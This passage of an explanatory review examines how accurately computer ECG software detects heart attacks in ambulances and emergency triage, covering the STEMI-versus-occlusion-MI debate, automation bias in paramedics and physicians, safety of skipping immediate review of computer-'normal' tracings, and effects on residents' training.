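The study measured a specificity of 100%, but it had only 100 controls, so the true figure could be as low as 96%. If 50 of 1,000 ambulance patients had a STEMI, a program with 96% specificity and 58% sensitivity would give 29 correct alarms and 38 false ones.

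The Hannover program used in Hong Kong's ambulances makes the opposite kind of error. *Diagnostic accuracy of a prehospital electrocardiogram rule-based algorithm for ST-elevation myocardial infarction* (Lai, Lui and colleagues, 2024) compared its readings of 2,210 ECGs from patients with chest pain with those of emergency physicians who had not seen the program's readings. Sensitivity was 94.6% and specificity 87.9%. The program missed about 6 of 112 STEMIs but gave 255 false alarms, so 29.4% of its STEMI readings were right. Early repolarization accounted for 97 of the false alarms, left bundle branch block (a conduction delay that itself raises the ST segment) for 40, and heart rates above 140 for 34.

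The Hannover program had already shown this tendency in the European comparison of nine programs. Lai and colleagues note that it detected more heart attacks there than the programs' combined result (79.0% versus 72.2%) but recognised fewer normal ECGs (86.6% versus 96.7%).

Lai and colleagues also cite studies of other programs. Cheung and colleagues tested Inovise software in a pilot study at one centre in Hong Kong, and Bosson and colleagues tested the Glasgow program on a LIFEPAK 15. Tanaka and colleagues pooled several studies in a meta-analysis. The news service HealthDay describes a comparison by Clark and colleagues, who ran two programs on the ECGs of 912 patients with a suspected heart attack or threatened one. The table applies each published sensitivity and specificity to Hong Kong's 112 patients with a STEMI and 2,098 without:

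| Study and program | Sensitivity | Specificity | STEMIs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai, Hannover | 94.6% | 87.9% | 6 | 255 |
| Bosson, Glasgow | 92.8% | 98.7% | 8 | 27 |
| Tanaka, pooled | 85.4% | 95.4% | 16 | 97 |
| Clark, Glasgow | 78% | 94% | 25 | 126 |
| Clark, LIFEPAK 12 | 78% | 91% | 25 | 189 |
| Bhalla, 12SL on LIFEPAK 12 | 58% | 100% | 47 | 0 |
| Cheung, Inovise | 53.8% | 99.6% | 52 | 8 |

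The table cannot be used to rank the programs, because the studies used different patients and different standards. The Glasgow program and the LIFEPAK 12 each appear twice, with quite different results. Only Clark's two rows come from the same tracings, on which the two programs detected the same number of heart attacks and differed slightly in false alarms.

Specificity can vary drastically depending on which patients a study includes. Bosson's sample included people without chest pain, and only 1.4% had a STEMI. Although Fakhri and colleagues used the same machine with settings meant to reduce false alarms, they found a specificity of 51.5% in a carefully selected STEMI population. Such selection excludes most people whose ECGs are easy to classify as negative.

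Studies also differ in how they treat unreadable tracings. Bhalla and colleagues counted the output "data quality prohibits interpretation" as a miss, while Lai and colleagues excluded 103 ECGs for which the Hannover program gave no interpretation.

Some STEMIs cannot be detected on the first ECG by either a computer or a physician. When Lai and colleagues used the diagnosis at discharge as the standard, the number of STEMIs the program had missed rose from 6 to 22. Their percentages imply about 116 patients with a discharge diagnosis of STEMI, for a sensitivity of about 81%. In 13 of the 22 missed cases, the ECG changed only after the patient had reached the emergency department.

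Results from emergency departments vary as widely. *The Comparison of Physician to Computer Interpreted Electrocardiograms on ST-elevation Myocardial Infarction* (Mawri, Michaels and colleagues, 2016) found that the computer missed 102 of 340 STEMIs (30%). A study cited in *From STEMI to occlusion MI* found that the computer's reading of the first emergency ECG had a sensitivity of only 35%. Mawri's figure probably overstates the computer's sensitivity, because the sample included only patients who had an emergency catheterization and so would have left out anyone whose STEMI both the computer and the physicians missed.

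### Who acts on the reading

A false or missed detection matters most where nobody checks the computer's reading. In Hong Kong, ambulance crews record ECGs but have no training in interpreting them. They send every tracing to an emergency physician and also telephone if the computer reports STEMI. The hospital prepares its resuscitation room only if the physician agrees.

In Rotterdam, the software has more authority. If it finds enough ST elevation in a patient with chest pain that suggests a heart attack, the crew drives directly to a hospital that can reopen the artery. If there is too little elevation but the total ST deviation is large, an expert reads the ECG online. If the software classifies the ECG as a rhythm or conduction disorder, the patient normally goes to a hospital without a catheterization service, unless the crew strongly suspects a heart attack. If the software misses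 a heart attack under this system, the error can affect treatment without influencing any physician's judgment, because the software's reading helps determine whether a cardiologist sees the ECG.

Some hospitals have used the computer's reading to alert staff. *Push Notifications Reduce Emergency Department Response Times to Prehospital ST-segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* describes alerts sent to an emergency department when an ambulance ECG arrived with a computer reading of STEMI. Min, Ryu and colleagues (2014) studied a hospital that had relied on emergency physicians to activate the catheterization laboratory, then switched to a single page triggered by the ECG machine's reading. If the Hannover program triggered such pages for Hong Kong's ambulance patients, about seven in ten would be false alarms. Lai and colleagues advise against diverting patients on the program's reading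 alone.

People also raise false alarms. Pilbery and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 31% of paramedics' referrals for emergency catheterization were false alarms. *Factors Associated With False-Positive Emergency Medical Services Triage for Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* links false alarms from one ambulance service to poor recordings, atrial fibrillation, a fast sinus rhythm and one brand of monitor. According to *Prehospital 12-Lead ECG Teletransmission in Acute Coronary Syndromes*, remote reading by a specialist has a higher positive predictive value than the crew's reading alone. But Lai and colleagues cite misdiagnosis rates of 6% to 8% for remote readers.

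In Northern Ireland, where paramedics telephone a specialist "activator nurse", Iftikhar and colleagues examined 1,464 patients whom one hospital declined for emergency catheterization from 2015 to 2017. None had a STEMI, but the computer had suggested an acute heart attack in 722 of them (49.3%), so the service evidently did not follow the computer automatically.

The nurses' own readings suggested a heart attack in 634 of these patients, and they agreed with the computer in 54.1% of cases. If the nurses and the computer had each made the diagnosis as often as they did, but at random, they would have agreed in about 50%. But the study leaves out the patients whom the hospital accepted. Nurse and computer probably agreed more often about those patients, and any false alarm that the nurses followed would be in that group.

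### Blocked arteries without enough ST elevation

Most of these studies judged the software by the STEMI criteria or by diagnoses that depend on them. A program can match the criteria perfectly and still miss a blocked artery. Some physicians, notably the emergency physician Stephen Smith, argue that the criteria themselves are the problem, because emergency treatment targets the blockage and ST elevation is only one sign of it. They want to replace STEMI with occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI).

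*From STEMI to occlusion MI* traces the problem to the original trials of clot-dissolving drugs, which used rudimentary ECG analysis and did not confirm heart attacks by examining the arteries. In a meta-analysis of later studies covering 40,777 patients with NSTEMI, Khan and colleagues found that a quarter had a completely blocked artery when their arteries were eventually examined. Those patients were nearly twice as likely to die as the ones with an open artery.

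A meta-analysis by de Alencar Neto and colleagues, summarised in *Reevaluating STEMI*, found that ST elevation detected 43.6% of blocked arteries, while a wider set of signs detected 78.1%. The wider set includes unusually tall T waves, slight elevation with a matching dip in the opposite leads, and ST depression in V1 to V4. Its specificity was 94.4%, according to *Bayesian Diagnosis of Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*. The 43.6% figure comes from only three studies, so it is less precise than it looks. *Evidence for Electrocardiographic Patterns* reports a sensitivity of 44% to 72% and a specificity of 63% to 97% for the STEMI criteria.

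The largest recent test is DIFOCCULT-3, a trial with 6,007 patients in which some interventional cardiologists followed the OMI approach and others the STEMI approach. *The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm* (Aslanger and Aggul, 2026) reports on the 4,089 patients without diagnostic ST elevation. The OMI approach identified 63.7% of those with a blocked or nearly blocked artery, while the extra criteria that guidelines provide for high-risk NSTEMI identified 7.1%.

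The difference is huge, but the cardiologists in the OMI group used ultrasound, AI and their clinical judgment as well as the ECG, so the 63.7% doesn't measure the accuracy of ECG reading alone. Occlusions were also unusually common in the trial. It found them in 58% of the OMI group and 68% of the other group, while other studies of NSTEMI found them in a quarter to a third of patients. The trial's definition counted some arteries with reduced flow as occluded.

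This affects the number of false alarms. The OMI approach had a specificity of 79.9%. At the trial's high rate of occlusion, about four in five of the patients it selected for immediate treatment really had one. If only a quarter of patients had an occlusion, about half of those selected would not. (The abstract's own counts do not quite fit its percentages. It gives 1,115 of 2,195 patients as 46.2%, probably a misprint for 1,015.)

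Most guidelines still divide heart attacks into STEMI and NSTEMI, including the 2025 American guideline described in the American College of Cardiology's *ACC, AHA Issue New Acute Coronary Syndromes Guideline* (2025). *Occlusive Myocardial Infarction* explains that guidelines keep this division because it is simple and widely used. They do recommend immediate catheterization for some patients without ST elevation, such as those whose pain continues. Australia's new guideline goes further and includes ECG patterns of a blocked artery beyond ST elevation. The Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction appeared in August 2026. The list of its main changes that Nedungadi (2026) gives in *Top Things to Know*, for the American Heart Association, includes neither OMI nor a new ST threshold.

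Simplicity matters in an ambulance because a crew or a program can easily apply a limit in millimetres, whereas even advocates of OMI concede that the subtler signs are hard to learn. Ordinary readers may therefore be unable to reach the 78.1%. In a study reported by the European Society of Cardiology, human readers identified 42% of occlusive heart attacks, while a neural network identified 77%.

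An artery found blocked the next day may not have been blocked when the patient arrived, because arteries can close and reopen within hours. The definition of OMI in *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction* therefore includes patients whose artery was open when examined, provided that a blood test or ultrasound indicated a large heart attack. This is reasonable, but it means that some occlusions are inferred from other tests rather than seen.

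The most important objection to replacing the STEMI criteria is that the evidence for a benefit is much weaker than the evidence that the criteria miss many blocked arteries. Patients without STEMI die more often if they have a blocked artery, but they may differ in other ways from patients with an open one, and some of the extra deaths might happen even with immediate treatment. *Occlusive Myocardial Infarction* still leaves open whether earlier recognition and treatment improve outcomes.

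Manufacturers program conventional software to find ST elevation, so making it follow the STEMI criteria more exactly would do little for patients who never meet them. In the study where the software's sensitivity for STEMI was 35%, its sensitivity for any occlusion was 21%.

### Whether physicians miss what the computer misses

A high miss rate does not show that the software causes physicians to miss heart attacks. All 102 of Mawri's patients whose heart attacks the computer missed still had an emergency catheterization, so somebody made the diagnosis. Physicians might still have recognised these heart attacks sooner, or recognised others as well, without the computer's text.

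Mawri and colleagues come closest to measuring a delay. Until June 2006, a triage nurse reviewed the first ECG at their hospital. From July, an emergency physician read it within 10 minutes. The median time from arrival to opening the artery fell from 113 to 85 minutes.

Quicker reading probably explains only a small part of the 28-minute difference, because the median time to activation of the catheterization laboratory fell by just 3 minutes, from 19 to 16. The two groups were also treated in different years between 2003 and 2009, and other parts of the process may have improved during that time. The study compared two ways of organising the first review, so it does not isolate the effect of a missing computer diagnosis on a physician.

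A comparison of treatment times by computer reading would be hard to interpret because the computer tends to miss subtle tracings. Suppose that physicians ignore the computer and take 10 minutes to recognise a clear STEMI and 30 minutes to recognise a subtle one. Of 100 patients with STEMI, 70 have clear tracings and 30 have subtle ones, and the computer identifies 63 of the clear STEMIs and 12 of the subtle ones. Physicians would then take an average of 13 minutes when the computer had identified the STEMI and 24 minutes when it had not. The computer's misses would appear to cause an 11-minute delay, even though the physicians had ignored the computer.

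Pilbery and colleagues avoided this problem with an online crossover experiment, in which 150 British paramedics completed both phases. They had up to 60 seconds per ECG to decide whether it showed a STEMI. They read 12 ECGs, then read the same ones at least two weeks later, with the computer's message shown only on those where it had been hidden the first time. The messages were wrong on half of the ECGs.

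| Correct answers | Message hidden | Message visible |
|---|---|---|
| Computer right | 84% | 87% |
| Computer wrong | 77% | 71% |

Wrong computer messages made paramedics less accurate, and this effect was unlikely to be due to chance (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.81). The gain in accuracy from correct messages was less certain (odds ratio 1.80, 0.84 to 4.91). Where the computer was wrong, paramedics were right only without the message in 128 pairs of readings and right only with it in 77, a net loss of 51 correct answers in 900 readings. Some of these changes must be ordinary inconsistency in paramedics' readings.

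Even this does not settle the question, because half of the wrong messages were false alarms on tracings that only resembled a STEMI, and half were failures to report a real one. The published percentages combine the two, so the false alarms could have caused the whole loss. The participants were also paramedics, not physicians, and the study was a pilot for a larger trial.

The other experiments provide even less evidence that physicians relax when the computer gives no alarm. In the survey by Knoery and colleagues, a low computer certainty of STEMI made no significant difference to accuracy, but most of the tracings were not STEMIs, so a low figure was usually right. *Artificial intelligence-assisted electrocardiogram interpretation improves door-to-balloon time* (Xi and Shroff, 2024) summarises a randomized trial by Lin and colleagues in which AI-assisted triage led to faster treatment,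 but this is evidence only that a good alarm helps.

There is therefore little evidence that the software's misses cause physicians to miss heart attacks, though research on omission errors in other fields gives reason to expect this effect. Pilbery's data could provide a first estimate, at least for paramedics. Each participant read three STEMIs that the computer had missed, both with and without the computer's message, which gives 450 pairs of readings to compare.

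## Whether a tracing the computer calls normal can wait

Few patients who have an ECG at triage turn out to have a STEMI. To find those few within the recommended 10 minutes, technicians or nurses take every tracing to an emergency physician, who interrupts other work to look at it. Some researchers have proposed exempting tracings labeled normal by the software from this immediate review. The physician who later examines the patient would still read them, so an incorrect label would delay the diagnosis, sometimes by hours in a busy department.

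### The interruptions

*A prospective analysis of time to screen protocol ECGs* (Villarroel, Houghton and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,768 triage ECGs over four months at a Massachusetts hospital. Technicians took a median of 2.8 minutes to get each one checked, interrupting senior physicians 14.6 times a day. The software classed 33.7% of the tracings as normal and 11.2% as "otherwise normal", its label for minor findings such as a slow sinus rhythm. Exempting both groups from this check would have spared the department six or seven interruptions a day.

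Noll, Alvey and colleagues (2018), in *The utility of the triage electrocardiogram for the detection of ST-segment elevation*, counted 608 triage ECGs in eight days at a Detroit hospital. They excluded patients with very slow or fast heart rates and found no STEMI on the other 538 tracings, although 16 of those patients had an NSTEMI and one developed the ECG changes of a STEMI later in the visit. The department diagnosed about 50 STEMIs a year. Noll and colleagues estimated $54,295 in charges for triage ECGs per STEMI detected. At $125 per ECG, that is about 434 tracings.

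### Five studies of normal readings

Hughes, Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms*, collected 855 triage ECGs at the University of North Carolina, of which GE's 12SL program labeled 222 normal. Cardiologists disagreed with 13 of those readings. Two emergency physicians then judged whether any of the 13 would have changed a patient's care at triage, and one physician thought that one patient needed a bed immediately. Counting only that patient's reading as wrong, 221 of the 222 were correct (99.5%), which the paper reports as a negative predictive value of 99% (95% confidence interval 97% to 99%).

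*Emergent cardiac outcomes in patients with normal electrocardiograms in the emergency department* (Winters, Dhillon and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 989 ECGs that the computer had called normal. Cardiologists disagreed with 184 of the readings, and the difference was potentially significant for 60 (6.1% of the total), mostly because of changes in the ST segment or T wave. The study's main outcome was catheterization within four hours of arrival, and no patient had one. According to the podcast Emergency Medical Minute, six patients had one later, and two of them needed treatment. One received three stents in an old bypass graft. The other, whose catheterization had already been scheduled, had bypass surgery.

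The largest study is *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG in Emergency Department Triage*, by Deutsch and colleagues at the Massachusetts hospital. It covers 1,170 normal readings and 1,105 "otherwise normal" ones, also from 12SL. Cardiologists disagreed with 74 of the 2,275 readings but saw no STEMI. No patient left the hospital with a diagnosis of a heart attack or threatened heart attack, and 98.6% went home from the emergency department.

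*Safety and accuracy of the computer interpretation of normal ECGs at triage* (Langlois-Carbonneau, Dufresne and colleagues, 2024) tested the same program at a hospital in Quebec. Emergency physicians agreed with 1,028 of its 1,051 normal readings, and cardiologists agreed with 1,037. But the care of three patients changed. Two went urgently to the catheterization laboratory, and the third was moved to the resuscitation area and had their coronary arteries examined the next day.

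Contrary to the other studies, a British pilot study concluded that physicians should still see every triage ECG immediately. Tabner, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Can an ECG performed during emergency department triage and interpreted as normal*, randomly chose 40 ECGs that the computer had read as normal, all from patients in Derby without chest pain. Two emergency physicians read them without seeing the computer's text or any details about the patients. In 19 cases, at least one physician wanted to change the patient's care at triage, for example by ordering a blood test or looking up old ECGs. Both wanted a change in only five.

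| Study | Normal readings | What counted as a wrong reading | Wrong readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes | 222 | Cardiologist disagreed, and an emergency physician would have changed care | 1 (0.5%) |
| Tabner | 40 | At least one of two emergency physicians would have changed care | 19 (48%) |
| Winters | 989 | Catheterization within four hours | 0 |
| Deutsch | 2,275 | Cardiologist saw a STEMI | 0 |
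| Langlois-Carbonneau | 1,051 | Care changed in the emergency department | 3 (0.3%) |

Most of the spread comes from the third column. Hughes and Tabner both relied on emergency physicians' opinions, but Hughes's two physicians saw only the 13 tracings that a cardiologist had already questioned. If they had read all 222, they would probably have wanted changes for more patients. Tabner's physicians knew nothing about the patients, and the triage nurse may already have had some of the information they requested. Their poor agreement also makes the 48% a weak estimate of how many patients needed anything.

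The studies differed in which readings they counted as "normal". Deutsch and colleagues included "otherwise normal" readings, while Hughes and colleagues accepted only "normal ECG". On some GE machines, the hospital's settings can also change an "abnormal" classification to "normal".

### How little a negative predictive value of 99% can mean

A negative predictive value close to 100% is easy to achieve when the disease is rare. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal”*, by Karim and colleagues, estimates that about 1.5% of Americans who come to an emergency department with chest pain have a blocked artery that does not meet the STEMI criteria. (The paper's own figures, 170,000 cases among 10 million visits, give 1.7%.) Out of 10,000 such patients, 150 would have a blocked artery of this kind. Three imaginary programs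 would do as follows:

| | Calls every ECG normal | Calls 40% normal at random | Calls 40% normal if the artery is open, 10% if it is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal readings | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,955 |
| Blocked arteries among them | 150 | 60 | 15 |
| Negative predictive value | 98.5% | 98.5% | 99.6% |

The program in the first column is useless, yet its negative predictive value is 98.5%. A program that detects most of the blocked arteries has a value only about one percentage point higher. Hughes's confidence interval, 97% to 99%, includes 98.5%, though the outcome in that study was "would change care at triage" rather than a blocked artery.

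STEMIs are rarer still at triage. If one triage ECG in 434 comes from a patient with a STEMI, as the Detroit figures suggest, a program that called every tracing normal would have a negative predictive value of 99.77% for STEMI.

*External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm for the early diagnosis* (2026), a newer and larger study, reports a lower but more informative negative predictive value. It tested a deep-learning model against the final diagnoses of 5,031 patients. The model ruled out a heart attack in 706 of them and was wrong about 23, a negative predictive value of 96.7%. Its sensitivity of 97.6% implies that about 19% of all the patients had a heart attack, so calling everyone normal would have given a value of only 81%. All 23 missed cases were NSTEMIs, and 13 were of a type that results from strain on the heart, not from a new clot. However, the model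 could rule out a heart attack in only 14% of the patients, whereas conventional software called 45% of the Massachusetts tracings normal or otherwise normal.

### What zero misses can prove

A study can find no misses even if misses sometimes happen. If the true share of wrong readings is *r*, the chance of finding none in *n* readings is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n* (the rule of three). For Winters's 989 readings, 3/*n* is 0.3%, so even if one patient in 330 needed an urgent catheterization, the study would have had about a 5% chance of finding none. For Deutsch's 2,275 readings, 3/*n* is 0.13%, or one in 760.

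Deutsch and colleagues give 99.6% as the lower limit of the negative predictive value, which is more cautious than necessary. They use a stricter 97.5% limit, for which the rule becomes 3.7/*n*, so with 2,275 readings the lower limit should be 99.84%. A limit of 99.6% corresponds to a sample of roughly 820 to 1,050. The team had planned for at least 1,000 readings of each kind, and a calculation based on 1,000 would give 99.6%, but the paper does not explain the figure.

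The difference matters because a limit of 99.6% is below the 99.77% that a program would get in Detroit by calling every tracing normal. The corrected limit of 99.84% is just above it, so the data do suggest, though only narrowly, that a normal reading makes a STEMI less likely. This holds only if STEMIs are about as common at triage in Massachusetts as in Detroit.

The sample may also be incomplete, because it relied on technicians to put a copy of each ECG in a collection box. Recruitment lasted about 22 months, excluding a long pause during the pandemic. At the rate Villarroel and colleagues recorded, the hospital would have produced roughly 4,500 normal and otherwise normal readings in that time, about twice as many as the study includes. If technicians were more likely to skip the box when a physician reacted urgently to a tracing, the missing half would contain more heart attacks than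 the half the team analysed.

Smith and other critics had already objected to the size of these studies. A post on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, *Should Emergency Physicians be interrupted by ECGs that are read as “Normal”*, notes that Hughes's confidence interval allows for 3% of normal readings containing an important error. The post describes a 30-year-old man with severe chest pain whose first tracing the computer called a "normal ECG". The emergency physician noticed slight ST elevation in the lower leads with a matching dip in lead aVL, and ordered another ECG. Fifteen minutes later the STEMI was obvious, and the patient had a completely blocked artery.

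### Cardiologists as the standard

The critics' other main objection is that several of these studies check the computer's reading against a cardiologist's instead of against what happened to the patient. McLaren, in *Chest pain and computer ‘normal’ ECG. Wait for troponin?*, discusses a 68-year-old woman from the Quebec study. The emergency physician saw slight ST elevation on her first ECG, a blood test later showed damage to the heart, and she had an emergency catheterization. Her final diagnosis was STEMI. But the cardiologist who read the ECG without knowing any of this called it normal, so the study counted the computer's reading as accurate.

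The case also partly supports the proposal. A physician looked at the tracing at once and saw the ST elevation, but the blood test, not the ECG, led to the catheterization. Reading the tracing later might therefore have made no difference to the patient.

However, blood tests are not a dependable substitute for a prompt reading, because they measure troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and its level takes time to rise. McLaren describes a 50-year-old who had had chest pain for an hour. The computer called the ECG normal, and the first troponin level was also normal. An emergency physician recognised a blocked artery from the tracing and activated the catheterization laboratory, where cardiologists found a 99% blockage. A later troponin level was more than 600 times the first. The cardiologist who overread the ECG had noted only a non-specific abnormality of the ST segment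 and T wave.

This objection applies less to Deutsch and Winters, who also looked at what happened to patients. A heart attack from a blocked artery would normally appear in the discharge diagnosis whether or not the ECG met the STEMI criteria, and none of Deutsch's 2,275 patients had such a diagnosis. But the team did not follow patients after they left, and nearly all went home. If someone with a missed heart attack went to another hospital two days later, the computer's normal reading would still count as correct.

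Winters's main outcome has a different weakness, which is that the worst delays would not count as errors. A patient whose blocked artery everyone overlooked would be unlikely to reach the catheterization laboratory within four hours. This probably made little difference in the study, because only two of the 989 patients went on to need stents or bypass surgery.

### Heart attacks with a normal first reading

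Another approach is to start from patients with a known heart attack and check what the computer printed. McLaren's team did this in a seven-year review, which *Four patients with chest pain and 'normal' ECG* summarises. The review covered 394 emergency patients for whom physicians activated the catheterization laboratory and who had a coronary blockage that needed treatment. The computer's first reading was "normal" or "otherwise normal" for 16 of them (4.1%).

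Emergency physicians recognised six of the 16 from the first ECG. Those six reached the catheterization laboratory after an average of 80 minutes, compared with 238 minutes for the other ten. Prompt reading may not explain all of the difference, because the six may have had clearer tracings or worse symptoms. But an extra delay of more than two and a half hours is long when heart muscle is dying.

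The same figures show the limits of immediate review. Physicians overlooked ten of the 16, although their job was to read the tracings promptly. The printed "normal" may have contributed, but the study did not compare them with physicians who did not see it, and some of the tracings were hard to read. For one patient with a completely blocked artery, the computer and the overreading cardiologist both called the first ECG normal, and another one an hour later.

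The 4.1% is probably too low for blocked arteries in general, because the review left out patients whom physicians treated as having an NSTEMI, and software is more likely to read their ECGs as normal. For the patients it included, a normal reading was a poor reason to doubt the diagnosis. Relias Media's *computer interpreted ecgs sometimes miss acute coronary occlusion* reports that 18 of the 536 patients who had an emergency examination of the coronary arteries had started with a normal reading, and apparently 16 of those 18 had a blockage that needed treatment.

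Of the 42 patients in Karim's series of proven heart attacks with a normal or otherwise normal reading, 37 had that reading on their first ECG. Twenty-six patients had no flow through the affected artery. Of the 57 ECGs that the computer had called normal, 46 showed slight ST elevation, 46 showed a matching change in the opposite leads, and 41 had unusually large T waves. A deep-learning model made by Powerful Medical detected the heart attack on the first ECG in 34 of the 42 patients.

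The series proves that a normal reading does not exclude a blocked artery, but it cannot show how often this happens, because nobody counted the normal readings from which the cases came. Most of the cases came from Smith's blog, where he had posted them over ten years because they were instructive, and a co-author supplied 11 more. Each case also had to include an ECG on which Smith recognised the heart attack, so the series excluded patients whose tracings showed even an expert no sign of one. This makes the missed signs look easier to find than they are and favours the model. One author worked for Powerful Medical.

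### Missed heart attacks against interruptions

The two sides' findings are more compatible than they appear. Among 100,000 triage ECGs, with one STEMI per 434 as in Detroit, about 230 would come from patients with a STEMI. If the software labeled 4.1% of those tracings normal, as in McLaren's review, it would miss about nine. It would call about 40,000 of the 100,000 tracings normal, so roughly one normal reading in 4,200 would be a missed STEMI. A study of 2,275 normal readings would then contain about half a case on average, and more often than not it would find none. Deutsch's result is therefore to be expected even if McLaren's 4.1% is right.

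The share of normal readings that conceal a blocked artery is probably higher for blockages that do not meet the STEMI criteria, but it is much less certain. Karim and colleagues cite an older study in which 7.9% of all patients with heart attacks had a normal ECG. If the same were true of the 1.5% of chest-pain patients with a subtle blockage, about one normal reading in 340 would conceal such a blockage. At that rate, Deutsch's sample, in which 58% of patients had chest pain, would have included about four concealed blockages. It had none, so the true rate in that sample was probably lower. Karim and colleagues also believe that 7.9% is too high for arteries that are still blocked.

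The number of interruptions needed to help one patient depends on which of these figures is used. In Quebec, care changed for one patient per 350 normal readings. At 2.8 minutes each, technicians would spend about 16 hours getting 350 tracings checked. The yield is far smaller for STEMI alone. Physicians in McLaren's review recognised six of the 16 cases with a normal first reading. At that rate, they would recognise three or four of the nine cases in the example above, or one for about every 11,000 normal readings.

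If the Quebec figure is right, exempting normal readings makes patients safer overall only if more than one in 350 interruptions does as much harm as a delay would do to the one patient in 350 who benefits from an immediate reading. If the STEMI figure is right, the threshold is one in 11,000. The Quebec figure may overstate the benefit, since an immediate reading may not have helped all three patients. The STEMI figure understates it, because it leaves out every other kind of blocked artery and other findings a physician might act on. For example, six patients in Winters's series had dangerously high potassium, though only one had an ECG change the cardiologist considered potentially significant.

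Nobody has measured how often an interruption for an ECG harms another patient. Westbrook, Raban and colleagues observed physicians directly and linked interruptions to errors in *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue*. But busy shifts bring more of both, so the link may partly reflect workload. Soares, Price and colleagues note in *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation* that several experiments on surgery, clinical decisions and ordering drugs found no effect from interruptions.

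Soares and colleagues ran an experiment with 35 emergency physicians. The physicians watched videos of a student presenting complicated patients, and every minute they had 15 seconds to read an ECG, an X-ray or a laboratory result from a different patient. Later they read a second set without the videos. They classified 89% of the ECGs correctly during the videos and 91% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when they were unsure of a reading, they were less accurate during the videos. So physicians can usually read an ECG properly while they are doing something else. The proposal to skip normal readings is based on the opposite concern, that the interruption will harm the patient the physician was already treating.

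The proposal would also remove only a modest number of interruptions. Soares and colleagues cite rates of 5 to 15 an hour for an emergency physician. A department with one physician on duty around the clock would have 120 to 360 a day, and skipping six or seven ECGs would reduce them by 2% to 6%. The share would be smaller with several physicians on duty, although a hospital with as many triage ECGs as Detroit's would gain more. Clay Smith, who is not the Smith who writes the ECG blog, commented on Winters's study that he would rather start by removing pop-up messages from the electronic record.

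Each reading also takes little time. Ken Grauer, commenting on four cases from McLaren's review, writes that he needed less than five seconds per tracing to see that the patient needed prompt catheterization. He is an expert, and he knew that all four patients had chest pain and that the cases were chosen to be instructive. The ten misses in that review suggest that ordinary emergency physicians would do much worse at that speed.

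### Hospitals that have changed their rules

Some British hospitals have already stopped requiring an immediate check of some tracings the computer calls normal. *ECG TRIAGE TOOL* (Considine and McCrimmon, 2024), a chart from the Scottish health service, requires a senior doctor to sign every ECG from a patient with chest pain as soon as possible, whatever the computer printed. For other patients, an ECG with the reading "Normal Sinus Rhythm" needs no signature and goes with the patient's card to whoever examines them.

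This keeps the check for the patients most likely to have a heart attack. But the chart's list of other symptoms includes shortness of breath, upper abdominal pain and arm pain without an injury, all of which a heart attack can cause. The exemption also covers the kind of patient in Tabner's study, in which at least one physician wanted to change the care of almost half of the patients. "Normal sinus rhythm" describes only the rhythm, and software can print it above "possible anterior infarct", so the rule is safe only if staff limit it to printouts with no other statement.

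An emergency department in north-west England went further and dropped the check for every normal reading. *Accuracy of machine electrocardiogram interpretation and implementation of a de-prioritization protocol* (Stanley, Sonksen and colleagues, 2025) compared 153 normal readings from the department's Mindray machines with the opinions of two cardiologists. It reports a negative predictive value of 94.1%, but counts a reading as correct if either cardiologist agreed with it. Both agreed with only 106 of the 153 (69.3%). The team judged that none of the disputed tracings had needed immediate review.

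After the change, patients who went on to the hospital's same-day care unit got there an average of 3.4 hours after their ECG, compared with 9.9 hours before. Skipping a brief look at a tracing can hardly explain the whole difference. Stanley and colleagues compared only two five-day periods, and they warn that a new records system had made the recorded times less reliable. They did not measure how often physicians were interrupted, or follow up the patients whose ECGs had waited to find out whether any had a heart attack.

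## Learning to read electrocardiograms with the computer's answer on the page

Many physicians who check computer readings learned to read ECGs from tracings that already had the computer's diagnosis printed on them. Seeing that diagnosis can change how a resident interprets the tracing, as it did in Tsai's trial, and can also affect how well the resident reads ECGs without it a year later.

The computer's reading can affect a resident's diagnosis and learning in opposite ways. A resident who copies a correct reading of second-degree heart block gets the diagnosis right but may be no better at recognising the next case. Another resident may accept a false reading of atrial fibrillation, hear from a cardiologist the next day that lead V1 showed small P waves, and check that lead from then on.

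### Skill at each stage of training

The usual reference for reading skill is Cook and colleagues' 2020 meta-analysis of 78 studies, which NEJM Journal Watch summarised. Average accuracy ranged from 42% for medical students to 75% for cardiologists and cardiology fellows, though these figures are now historical. Training raised accuracy, but only to a median of 67%.

Two newer sets of figures separate residents by year of training. One is from a study cited in *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research*. The other is from *Implementation of a longitudinal, near-peer ECG didactic curriculum*, in which Kaye, Khan and colleagues (2023) tested internal medicine residents in Buffalo on eight ECGs at a time.

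| Correct answers | First year | Second year | Third year or later | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study in the eye-tracking review | 73.3% | 77.8% | 84.4% | 93.3% |
| Buffalo | 63% | 67% | 73% | – |

Each team chose its own tracings, so the trend within a row is more informative than the difference between rows. Emergency and critical care residents in Addis Ababa scored far lower, averaging 29.4% on 15 ECGs in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Akalu, Nigatu and colleagues, 2025).

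Senior residents read electrocardiograms better than junior ones, and most have presumably seen the computer's printed readings throughout their training. So the readings probably don't stop people from learning, but these figures can't show whether the residents would have learned faster without them.

Residents' confidence is a poor measure of what they have learned. In Buffalo, third- and fourth-year residents felt much more comfortable reading ECGs than first-year residents did, by about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals vary). They were more accurate by only half a standard deviation, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.115).

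### How the text could help or hinder learning

A resident who reads a tracing before looking at the computer's text learns within seconds where the two readings differ. The cardiologist's overreading may take a day, and the resident may never see it. The text can also name a rare diagnosis that the resident would not have considered, although the software often misses such diagnoses, as it did in De Bie's comparison and in the Romanian schools.

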